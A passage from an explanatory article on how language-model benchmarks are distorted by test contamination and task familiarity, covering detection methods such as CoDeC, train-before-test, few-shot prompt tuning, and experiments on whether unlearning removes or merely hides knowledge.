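It is debatable whether all of this is contamination. One of the MBPP duplicates is a function that flattens a nested list, which any programming course might include. Training on such duplicates also raised Olmo 3's score on a different programming test from 55% to 67%, which looks like ordinary learning. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. By that standard, a textbook exercise that teaches students how to solve an exam question would also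 count as contamination. Whether the duplicates matter depends on the claim, since a high MBPP score is fair evidence that a model can write common short functions but poor evidence that it can work out unfamiliar ones.

### Using in-context learning to detect contamination

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA method for doing this, Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), which relies on the same quick learning that confounds other tests.

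The model doesn't answer any questions. CoDeC uses only the probability that the model gives to each token of a text it is shown. The logarithm of a probability is zero for certainty and increasingly negative for less likely tokens, so a higher average means that the model found the text more predictable. The method has four steps:

1. Show the model one item from the dataset and record the average log-probability of its tokens.
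2. Put another randomly chosen item from the same dataset in front, and record the average for the original item again.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second to get the change, Δ(x).
4. Repeat this for all *N* items and count the share for which the change is negative.

The contamination score is

S = (1/N) Σ 1[Δ(xᵢ) < 0]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Zawalski and colleagues average each Δ over five random choices of the item in front, and skip the first ten tokens, where the jump from one text to the next would distort the result.

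Here is an invented dataset of five items:

| Item | Log-probability alone | With another item in front | Δ | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.10 | −1.85 | +0.25 | No |
| 2 | −1.40 | −1.52 | −0.12 | Yes |
| 3 | −0.95 | −1.10 | −0.15 | Yes |
| 4 | −1.75 | −1.70 | +0.05 | No |
| 5 | −1.20 | −1.23 | −0.03 | Yes |

Three of the five changes are negative, so S = 3/5 = 60%. The average change is zero, but the score ignores the size of the changes, so it counts item 5 as heavily as item 3. Five items are far too few in practice, since the standard error would be about 22 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 for 1,000 items.

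The score is based on the idea that a model can still learn from a dataset it hasn't trained on. School maths problems, for example, often tell a short story with a few quantities and then ask a question, so seeing one helps the model predict the next. Zawalski and colleagues tested this on Pythia 1.4B, an open model that hadn't trained on such problems, using one problem about the make-up of a school class and another about ticket prices. Most words in the class problem became more predictable when the ticket problem came first. When they repeated the test with two physics abstracts from a collection the model had trained on, nearly every word in the second abstract became less predictable. The model had already learned what physics abstracts look like, so it had nothing to learn from the extra one.

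That explains why context doesn't help with familiar data, but not why it lowers the model's confidence. If the extra item made no difference, confidence would rise about as often as it fell and the score would be near 50%, but training data often scores close to 100%. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that the context disrupts memorised sequences. Another reason may be that any preceding text lowers confidence slightly, and a model makes up the loss only if it learns something from that text. In their tests, confidence also usually fell when the context came from an unrelated dataset.

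### What the scores can and cannot separate

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models whose training data is public, comparing datasets the models had trained on with material published later. They report the result as the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen training dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

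| Method | What it measures | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CoDeC | How often context lowers confidence | 99.9% |
| Zlib ratio | Predictability, adjusted for how well the text compresses | 89.6% |
| Min-K% | Predictability of the least likely tokens | 78.5% |
| Loss | Average predictability | 75.7% |

The older methods struggle because text can be predictable just by being simple. CoDeC avoids this by comparing each item with itself.

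However, the two groups also contained different kinds of text, so a method could separate them partly on that basis. The training datasets included Wikipedia, physics papers and computer code, while the unseen material included new benchmarks, recent news and a log of the team's own chat messages. A second experiment avoided this problem by keeping the dataset the same. Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned four models on ten datasets, one at a time, and the score rose above 90% in every case, which shows that exposure raises it.

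After fine-tuning on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, a model also got high contamination scores on MMLU questions left out of the fine-tuning. Paraphrased training questions had a similar effect. This helps catch disguised leaks, but it means that the score detects familiarity with a type of text. It applies to a whole dataset and can't show that a model saw a particular question. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't even prove the dataset was in the training data.

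*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) independently tested CoDeC on datasets split into text that models had trained on and text that was held back. On proceedings of the European Parliament, CoDeC gave four Pythia models scores of 92–97% for the text they had seen and 96–98% for the text they hadn't. Many benchmarks come with an official training set that developers may legitimately use, so a high CoDeC score on the test questions could mean that a model trained on those questions or only on the official training set.

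Zawalski and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had a CoDeC score of 100% on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only 27% on its test questions. Alibaba had deliberately trained the model on the first set and removed training data that overlapped heavily with the second, so the researchers treat the gap as confirmation that CoDeC works. But the gap seems hard to reconcile with their MMLU result, where training on some questions raised the score for the rest.

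Low scores should be interpreted as carefully as high ones. Zawalski and colleagues advise treating scores above 80% as a strong warning and those below 60% as no evidence of contamination. Zarzecki and colleagues tested three sizes of OLMo 2, all of which had trained on the GSM8K training questions. On those same questions, the model with 1 billion weights scored 86%, the one with 7 billion 56% and the one with 13 billion 17%. By the suggested thresholds, the largest model's score is no evidence of contamination, even though it had trained on the questions. Zawalski and colleagues also noticed that large models score lower, and suggest that they rely less on memory. The OLMo 2 figures are at least as consistent with the test becoming less able to detect contamination as models grow. If so, a low score from one of today's leading models would be nearly worthless as evidence that it had not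 seen the questions.

Several other things move the score:

- Unseen datasets can reach 60% if their items have little in common, because one item then says little about the next. Four unrelated sources that each scored below 20% gave around 50% when mixed together.
- Added labels or changed spacing lower the score even for training data.
- OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because its training for conversation had left it bad at continuing plain text.

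CoDeC also needs the model's token probabilities. A tester without access to them would have to estimate them by asking the model many times.

The sensible way to use CoDeC is to run many models on one dataset and look for a model whose result differs from the rest. Zawalski and colleagues recommend this alongside their thresholds, and Zarzecki and colleagues think it is the best way to use the method. Researchers have begun to use CoDeC for routine checks. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for example, used it to audit its datasets before comparing ways of getting models to reason.

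### Detectors that disagree

Other methods don't settle the doubtful cases, because they often contradict one another. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (Samuel, Zhou and Zou, 2024) compared five of them on eight datasets. In a test of one method, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet picked the original wording of a GSM8K test question from a set of altered versions 91% of the time. In a test of a second, it identified which of four questions came next in the dataset 16% of the time, worse than guessing. In a test of a third, it was given the beginnings of ten questions and completed none of them correctly or nearly so.

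The first result suggests contamination and the others don't. Samuel and colleagues conclude that the methods can't all be valid. They point out that an original question often reads more naturally than an altered one, so a model could pass the first quiz without having seen the question. The methods also detect different traces, and a model might well have memorised a question without having memorised the neighbouring one. The methods' failure on a deliberately contaminated model is harder to excuse. Samuel and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on test questions with reworded answers, and none of the five methods reliably detected this.

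Newer methods haven't resolved the problem. Zarzecki and colleagues tested CoDeC and two other methods on 25 models, and 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. One of the other methods compares the suspect questions with a set the model has definitely not seen. It worked well when the two sets were closely matched, but it wrongly flagged OLMo 2 as having trained on two benchmarks, probably because those benchmarks' training and test questions differ in style or difficulty. The third method generates its own comparison set, but most benchmarks are too small for it to do that convincingly.

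Later training can also hide signs that a model has seen test questions. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) contaminated a Qwen model with benchmark questions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on clean questions. The loss method's AUC for telling seen questions from unseen ones fell from 75% to 61%, while the model's benchmark scores stayed about 7 points too high.

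### How much contamination changes scores and rankings

A tester can measure how much a score depends on the exact wording of the test without knowing what was in the training data. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compares accuracy on original questions with accuracy on paraphrases. Some paraphrases are harder than the originals. On one benchmark, models that hadn't seen the test did about 21 points worse on the reworded version, so Xiao and Cheng subtract the gap found in a model that hasn't seen the test. The remaining gap averaged 19 points for models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, and was about zero for models trained only on the official training questions. This comparison can therefore distinguish between those two kinds of training, which CoDeC fails to do.

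When Xiao and Cheng scored 47 public models on paraphrased questions instead of the originals, the ranking hardly changed, and no model moved more than three places. If contamination raises every score by a similar amount, a buyer can still use the ranking to choose a model, but the scores overstate what the models can do. All 47 models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may differ more in how much of the test was in their training data.

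The comparison missed models that had trained on the paraphrases, because they did better on the paraphrases than on the originals. Xiao and Cheng detected these models by adding newly written questions. Even new questions may not reveal the soft contamination that Spiesberger and colleagues describe, since training on rewritten MuSR problems helped just as much with problems the model had never seen.

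## Giving every model the same practice before the test

Olmo 3 got better at MuSR problems it had never seen after practising on similar ones. *Task familiarity* is earlier practice with the kind and format of question a test uses, rather than with the test's own questions. Two models that know the same amount can get different scores if one has had more of this practice.

Suppose two models each know 60% of the answers to an exam with four options per question. One has practised multiple-choice questions and always gives the letter that matches the answer it knows. The other is new to the format, manages this on half the questions and picks letters at random on the rest. If *f* is the share of questions on which a model copes with the format, its expected closed-book score is

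S = g + fk(1 − g)

where *k* is again the share of answers it knows and *g* the chance of a lucky guess. The first model scores 70% and the second 47.5%. The score depends only on the product of *f* and *k*, so it can't show whether a model lacks knowledge or practice. If the tester gives both models enough practice to bring *f* close to 1, any remaining difference comes from *k*, provided the practice didn't teach the models any of the answers.

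Developers have good reason to make models familiar with the question-and-answer format, since their customers ask questions and want answers in a usable form. Some developers put question-and-answer text into a model's main training, and others choose the training text by how well trial models trained on it do on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a direct way to choose the text, which is to score documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keep, by default, the top 10%.

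### Success on older datasets

In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) looked for signs that 12 models released between 2020 and 2023 had already practiced the tasks they were tested on. Task contamination means that a model's training data included worked examples of the task, so the model has practiced it even if the test prompt contains few or no examples. They ran the models on 16 classification datasets and compared each score with the score from always giving the most common label. The models beat this baseline much more often on datasets released before their training data was collected than on datasets released afterward.

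Li and Flanigan then picked out 51 model-dataset pairs in which the dataset was newer than the model's training data and the model failed to write an example of the task on request. The model beat the rule by a statistically significant margin in only one of the 51. Models fine-tuned on each dataset did about as well on the new datasets as on the old, so greater difficulty doesn't explain this result. From davinci-001 to davinci-002, two successive versions of GPT-3, scores rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones, although they rose on both across the whole GPT-3 series.

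The result of one in 51 is less striking because the 51 pairings probably lean towards weak models. A capable model might write a plausible example of a task without having seen one, and this would remove it from the comparison. Models that hadn't learned to follow instructions couldn't write examples, so they stayed in. Later models can do some unfamiliar tasks from material in the prompt, as the Kalamang translations showed.

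### Fine-tuning all the models on the same data

Outsiders can rarely find out how much practice a model has had. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed giving every model more practice. In their method, *train-before-test*, the tester fine-tunes all the models on the same practice questions before comparing their scores. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

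They tested 56 *base models*, which have had their main training on text but no later fine-tuning, with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. For the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the practice set was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. For the school maths problems of GSM8K, it was about 600,000 maths problems from two public collections. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted the equation

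A = r + α max(0, log C − c) + θN

A is a model's accuracy, r is the score from guessing, and C is the amount of computation used in the model's main training. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches the threshold c, then rises with slope α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, around when developers began to report including this kind of practice, and 0 for the others. θ is the difference in accuracy between newer models and older ones that used the same amount of computation.

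Before the practice, the newer models led by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Afterwards, their lead was half a point or less on both and no longer statistically significant. The older models had gained far more from the practice, and some went from scoring at chance to scoring well above it.

This could have happened because newer models had memorised test questions, but a change of format suggests otherwise. In a *cloze* test, the model never sees a list of lettered options. The tester computes how probable the model finds each possible answer as a continuation of the question and takes the most probable one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put the same questions in both formats, using MMLU, a common-sense test named HellaSwag, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC puzzles:

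| Test | Gap in cloze format (points) | Gap in multiple-choice format | Multiple-choice gap after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models had a significant lead only in the middle column. If they had memorised the answers or knew more, they should have led in the cloze format too. The practice questions came from other tests, so the models could learn the multiple-choice format from them without learning the answers.

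Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the lead artificially by fine-tuning a copy of each of the larger old models on the practice questions. The copies then scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. After the researchers gave the originals and copies the same further practice, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on both tests. This is better evidence than the comparison of old and new models, because the copies differed from the originals only in practice.

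### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers say an ability *emerges* when small models do no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly improve. Such jumps worry people who try to forecast what the next model can do, because tests of small models don't predict them.

With practice, the jump in accuracy appears in smaller models. Without it, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training. The threshold fell to 5.6 × 10²¹ after 6,400 practice questions and to 5.6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000, a 23-fold reduction from the threshold without practice. After 64,000 questions, accuracy also rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation. A straight line explained 95% of the variation between models, compared with 63% without practice.

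Small models may have had some knowledge all along, but with *f* near zero in the equation for *S*, they scored no better than guessing. If so, the apparent jump in knowledge was largely a jump in the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Researchers who want early warning of an ability can therefore fine-tune small models on the task instead of waiting for large ones to show it without fine-tuning. These results cover only two benchmarks and models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show that every sudden improvement has this cause.

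### Whether benchmarks agree on the best model

If unequal practice distorts scores, equalizing it should make different benchmarks rank models more consistently. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* by fine-tuning each of 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Without ties, two benchmarks put a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order with probability (1 + τ)/2.

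The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs ranked in the same order rose from 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The most extreme case was NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, whose average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

Some of this improvement may come from the choice of benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues dropped six candidates because fine-tuning behaved oddly on them, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. That is reasonable for a study of practice, but it removes tests on which the method might have worked badly. Agreement between benchmarks also doesn't prove a ranking is right, since ranking models by size would give the same order on every benchmark. After practice, the main factor behind the scores did closely follow the amount of computation used in training.

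The best evidence that fine-tuning didn't create the new rankings is that base models' perplexity on recent text, measured before fine-tuning, predicted their benchmark rankings afterward, with a τ of 0.78. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. It predicted the rankings much less well among models already fine-tuned to follow instructions, with a τ of 0.51.

### Practice without a training set

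Train-before-test needs suitable practice questions. Many tests don't come with any, and the choice of substitutes can affect scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned the same small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections. Its score on MATH-500 varied by over 16 percentage points depending on the collection.

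They therefore replaced the practice set with the test itself, using reinforcement learning in two stages:

1. The program takes one question with its correct answer. For MATH-500 this is a random problem from the easiest level. The model answers it 32 times in each round, and the program rewards the correct answers. This teaches the model what a proper answer looks like.
2. The program moves on to the test questions without their answers and trains the model by majority vote, as in TTRL, again with 32 answers per question.
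3. The tester scores the updated model on the test, averaging over 32 answers per question.

Repeating the procedure with different starting questions changed the MATH-500 score by less than 1 point. The first stage can be essential. On a test of diagnosis from hospital records, a small Qwen model that skipped it learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because when a model always gives the same answer, that answer always wins the vote.

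Wang and Heckel applied the method to several models that other teams had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to reason better. In the published scores, these variants led the base model by an average of 27.07 points. After all the models had the same practice, the average lead almost vanished, and the base model beat several variants. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task.

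One exception, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead. Its developers had trained it on answers written by a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. That training may have taught it methods the base model didn't have and couldn't find by voting among its own answers.

The figure of 27.07 probably overstates the effect of the practice. The scores before practice came from other teams' papers, with their own prompts and settings, while Wang and Heckel measured the later scores themselves. For example, the fine-tuned variant of a Llama model with 3 billion weights had a published MATH-500 score of 50.0% but got 46.3% after practice, so either the practice harmed it or the two tests differed. The base model rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, but the 0.6% reflects the format of its answers more than its mathematical ability.

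Training on the test questions could also have taught the models those particular questions. To check, Wang and Heckel split MATH-500 in half at random, trained models on one half (250 problems) and tested them on both. Scores on the two halves were almost the same, so the gain wasn't specific to the practised questions. But the check can't rule out help from memorised solutions, because a random split leaves both halves with problems that Qwen had apparently already memorised. The shrinking gap between the Llama models is better evidence on this point, since Llama had shown little sign of memorising the test.

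A harder objection is that the practice may have taught more than the test format. Many of the variants had been trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems, and Wang and Heckel gave the base model the same kind of training. The base model caught up, which shows that short training without an answer key can match longer training with one, but not that either taught only the format. Zuo and colleagues found that such training can raise a model's score more than 20 points above that of its initial majority vote, a gain that seems too large to attribute to familiarity with the format alone.

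The hospital test is a more convincing case of hidden ability. The score of Google's MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion weights, rose from 69.4% to 86%, although it had seen the correct diagnosis for only one patient. Two small Qwen models reached about the level of human doctors. But the models were given the whole file, and Wang and Heckel didn't try the version in which the model must decide which examinations to request.

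The method has practical limits too. In one comparison it took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, though supervised practice took 32 times as long. It doesn't suit programming tasks, where correct programs may look so different that a vote means little.

### Equal practice and unequal benefit

Train-before-test gives every model the same questions for the same number of rounds, but models may learn from them at different speeds. Suppose two models both start at 40% and would both reach 80% with unlimited practice. The fast learner closes half the remaining distance with every 1,000 examples, while the slow one needs 4,000:

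| Practice examples | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 46% |
| 4,000 | 78% | 60% |
| 16,000 | 80% | 78% |

If a tester stopped at 1,000 examples, the practice would have created a 14-point gap between models with the same starting score and the same limit.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that their causal argument works only if every model gets enough practice that more would no longer help. The older models caught up, which they take as some evidence that this happened. The training settings may also have favored the older models, since the usual settings lowered the scores of several recent ones. To test this on MMLU, they chose the best settings for each newer model and left the older models' settings unchanged. The two groups still differed by only half a point.

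Practice did not close the gap on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question, where the newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the practice questions, which mostly had four options, were a poor match for the exam. When they cut the exam to four options per question, the lead after practice was 1.6 points and no longer significant. Their explanation is plausible, but if testers attribute every remaining lead to practice that was too short or of the wrong kind, no experiment could show that the newer models were better. Testers can avoid this problem by fixing the practice in advance and plotting scores against the amount of practice to see whether they have levelled off.

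Defenders of the method also argue that comparisons should reward models for learning well from practice. Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, compares an ordinary benchmark to an exam that students sit without preparation, though some happen to have taken a course that overlaps with the questions. After equal preparation, the exam measures "who learns this best, given the same starting point". Zhang and colleagues call this a model's *potential*. They argue that it is the useful quantity for anyone choosing a model to adapt, and that ordinary testing remains the way to find out what a model can do as released.

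For a company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own data, it makes sense that a model that learns faster from practice scores higher. But the score then partly measures learning, so it can't also be a clean measure of prior knowledge, and we can no longer claim that practice merely uncovers what a model already had. To measure prior knowledge, it is better to use practice that teaches only the format, such as multiple-choice questions on other subjects, and to continue it until scores stop rising.

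The score after practice also describes a model that nobody has released. Before practice, the Pythia models did no better than guessing on MMLU, and a person who downloads one gets that performance. After practice, they followed much the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, but a user would have to train them further to get that result. For many commercial models, outsiders can't measure a score after practice because the owners don't let them fine-tune the models freely.

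### Practice by the tester

A model can also benefit from its tester's practice. Small changes to a prompt's wording can change a score a lot, so testers try several versions and keep the one that scores best on questions with known answers. A tester may then report that a model learned a task from five examples, even though choosing the prompt used hundreds more.

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) call this *tuned* few-shot learning. In *true* few-shot learning, the tester must choose the prompt and all other settings using only the few examples the model gets. Perez and colleagues measured the difference on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born, with about 12 candidate prompts for each kind and nine models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families.

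With five examples, a tester can still compare prompts by *cross-validation*. The model gets four of the examples and predicts the answer to the fifth. The tester repeats this until each example has been the fifth once, then keeps the prompt that gave the best predictions. Prompts chosen this way or by a similar method scored 5 to 7 points lower on average than the best prompts, which testers could identify only with extra labelled questions. With the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. Perez and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated how well models learn from a few examples.

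However, a tester may not need to find the best prompt. Schick and Schütze (2022), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model for each of 23 prompts, using 10 or 100 labelled examples. The copies then jointly labelled 1,000 further texts, and a final model learned from those labels. The final model consistently did better than the best single prompt, and as few as four prompts worked nearly as well as 23. The method also came close to non-expert humans on seven of the 11 practical tasks in a benchmark that had no extra labelled data for tuning.

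The two findings are compatible, since one concerns choosing a prompt and the other combining several. But the 1,000 unlabelled texts are also a form of practice, much like the test questions in Wang and Heckel's second stage. Their method likewise uses more information than its single labelled example. Its training settings differ between benchmarks, and if they chose those settings by checking scores, the test answers influenced the practice.

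Current models may be less sensitive to wording than GPT-3 was, but unequal effort is still a problem. A developer who spends weeks refining prompts for its own model and runs a rival's with a standard prompt has given only its own model that practice. Perez and colleagues recommend comparing a tuned method with ordinary training on the same total number of labelled examples, including those used for tuning. To compare models, the tester would have to give each one the same number of trial prompts and the same labelled questions for choosing among those prompts.

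## Telling whether fine-tuning revealed knowledge or taught it

Practice before a test makes models easier to compare, but it doesn't show where a correct answer came from. Suppose a model fails a question about a toxin. A tester fine-tunes it on a few hundred other questions about toxins, and the model then answers the original question correctly. The training either uncovered an answer that was already in the weights or supplied one, and the score is the same either way.

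Much of the research on this problem concerns *unlearning*, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. A developer might use it to keep a public model from explaining how to make a weapon. If harmless fine-tuning brings the knowledge back, the unlearning only hid it. But if the fine-tuning taught the model the same facts again, the unlearning may have removed them completely.

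### Savings and relearning time

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with human memory. The German psychologist Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), described how people gradually lose ideas until they can reproduce them "only with difficulty and in part". Someone who can't recall a list may still have some trace of it, so Ebbinghaus measured how much faster he learned it the second time. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, describe this measure, called *savings*, as the learning time saved relative to the first learning. If the first learning took L₁ and the second L₂, then

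savings = (L₁ − L₂) / L₁

A list that took 1,000 seconds to learn and 600 to relearn gives savings of 40%, even if the person couldn't recite any of it in between. Murre and Chessa prove that savings doesn't depend on how strongly the person originally learned the material.

The equivalent for a language model is *relearning time*, the number of fine-tuning steps needed to regain knowledge after unlearning. But nobody knows L₁ for a model, because it picked up each fact along with everything else in its training text. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, identify this missing baseline as the main flaw in using relearning time. If a model regains a fact in 50 steps, the fact may have been hidden, or 50 steps may be all the model needs to learn a new one. Some defences also deliberately slow fine-tuning, which lengthens relearning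 time without removing any knowledge.

### Testing facts that the training left out

Deeb and Roger avoid the question of speed by testing the model on facts that the fine-tuning didn't include. They begin with a strict definition of removal. Let θ be the model's weights after its original training, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and Y the answer to a question. The unlearning has fully removed the answer if and only if

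I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is *mutual information*, the number of bits that knowing one quantity reveals about another.

Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but in an imagined alternative world it was 1949 and the training text said so. Training would produce different weights in the two worlds. If unlearning removed the answer, nobody could tell from the unlearned weights which world they came from, whatever method they used. If the two years are equally likely beforehand, the answer carries one bit of information. Someone who could name the right year from the unlearned weights 90% of the time would show that at least 0.53 bits had survived.

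The definition works only for answers that nobody could guess. A rough sense of history is enough to rule out that an organisation was founded a million years ago, but not to choose between 1948 and 1949.

Nobody can retrain a large model on an alternative history, so Deeb and Roger estimate the surviving information with an experiment. They collect facts that are independent of one another, which means that knowing all but one of them doesn't help anyone guess the last. They then split the facts at random into a training set, T, and a test set, V:

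1. An unlearning method suppresses all the facts in T and V.
2. The tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on T.
3. The tester asks about V.

The facts in V can't be inferred from those in T, so if the model answers questions about V well after training on T, the answers must already have been in its weights. Training on T can recover them because the unlearning suppressed both sets together, and reversing the suppression for one set tends to reverse it for the other.

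Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and four sets of facts. The first set covered the years of major 20th-century events, and the second came from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. The third came from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The fourth consisted of randomly generated names and birth years, which the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning. For each set, T had 628 facts and V had 157.

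The researchers tried three unlearning methods. The first trains the model to do worse on the chosen facts while training it normally on other text, the second disrupts the model's internal activity when it reads about the chosen subject, and the third trains it on wrong answers. They set each method's strength so that the model kept at least 95% of its accuracy on other material. The unlearning used plain sentences, such as "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975", while the later training and testing used multiple-choice questions.

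They report the result as

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after training on T

Both models get the same practice with the question format, so the format alone can't explain a high recovery rate. For facts from the model's main training, the rate was at least 88% with every method. Training on T still restored most of the event dates even when one method's unlearning was strong enough to cut accuracy on other material to 25%.

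The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived because it doesn't account for guessing. Suppose the original model scores 80% on four-option questions. A model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 31% rather than zero. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%, which is 83% of the way from guessing to the original score. Even with this correction, most of the knowledge had survived.

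### A control that never had the facts

The argument depends on T revealing nothing about V. To check this, a tester can give the same training to a model that never learned any of the facts. Deeb and Roger did this with the random birthdays, and the model's best score on V was 31.2%. This is slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but they took the best result from several learning rates and lengths of training, which tends to raise the score.

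Comparing the tested model with the control gives three main outcomes:

| Tested model's score on V | Control's score on V | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Well above guessing | Near guessing | The weights still held the facts |
| Well above guessing | Well above guessing | T helps with V, or the questions are easy to guess |
| Near guessing | Near guessing | The facts are gone, or the training failed to bring them out |

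Deeb and Roger ran this control only on the birthdays. For the other three sets, the case for independence rests on how they chose the questions. That case is fairly convincing for the dates of unrelated events but less so for MMLU, where some questions call for reasoning that practice might improve. Deeb and Roger separated MMLU by subject to reduce this risk.

Small flaws in a dataset can make fine-tuning seem to recover forgotten knowledge. In an earlier version of Deeb and Roger's work, a few names appeared more than once among the birthdays, with different dates, and training on T seemed to restore the forgotten birthdays. Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates after a reviewer asked about them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three unlearning methods.

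In the corrected experiment, the recovery rate for birthdays was below 35% with those two methods but still high with the one that disrupts internal activity. If the original model scored close to 100%, as seems likely for facts it had just learned, a rate below 35% is about what a model with no information would get. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which unlearning can easily reverse. They warn that an unlearning method may look better when tested on facts added this way than on knowledge from the main training, but they tried only one such dataset.

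They also built a case in which they knew the facts were still in the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the layers until the model scored 98%, then froze those layers and ran the unlearning on the second half. The score dropped to 35%. Training on T brought it back to 83%, so the method can detect facts hidden this way.

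This test could still miss facts hidden in other ways. If unlearning suppressed each fact in a different part of the model, training on T might not restore the facts in V. A high score on V is therefore good evidence that the facts survived, but a low score is much weaker evidence that they are gone.

### Why similar sentences bring facts back

Fine-tuning on harmless data can restore unlearned knowledge, an effect called *benign relearning*. In an earlier benchmark, BLUR, relearning worked best with data on the same topic as the forgotten material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so models trained for longer on some topics than on others. When they gave every dataset the same number of training steps and took the best result reached during training, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For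 questions about Harry Potter, even meaningless Latin filler text restored about as much as passages about Harry. They measured recovery here by overlap with the wording of the original model's answers, so some of it may have been in phrasing rather than facts.

A more controlled experiment used a Llama 2 model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors through fine-tuning. Yoon and colleagues made it unlearn ten of them, then tested whether it could still name an author from a description such as "born in Kuwait City, Kuwait on 08/09/1956". They compared further training on other questions about the same authors, such as what genre they wrote in, with further training on questions that asked for the names of different authors in almost the same words as the test.

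Training on similarly worded questions worked much better than training on questions about the same authors. In one comparison, the model named 80% of the forgotten authors after 23 training steps on the similarly worded questions. It named none after 23 steps on questions about the same authors, even though those questions contained the names it had to produce. A control model that had never learned about the ten authors named none of them after either kind of training.

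The answers all followed a pattern like "The full name of the author is …", and Yoon and colleagues found that the unlearning mostly made the model less likely to write that pattern. When they wrote the opening of the answer themselves, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Fine-tuning on similar questions restored the pattern, and the model gave the right names again. When the researchers reworded the forgotten questions in many different ways before the unlearning, fine-tuning didn't bring the names back, and after enough unlearning, supplying the opening didn't either.

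These results don't weaken the inference from a successful recovery, because practice at naming other authors can't teach a model who was born in Kuwait City on a particular day, and the control confirms this. But they make a failed recovery weaker evidence of lost knowledge, since a tester who used only questions about the same authors would have concluded that the names were gone. Relearning time is also harder to interpret, because it depends on the wording of the training data as well as on what the model retains.

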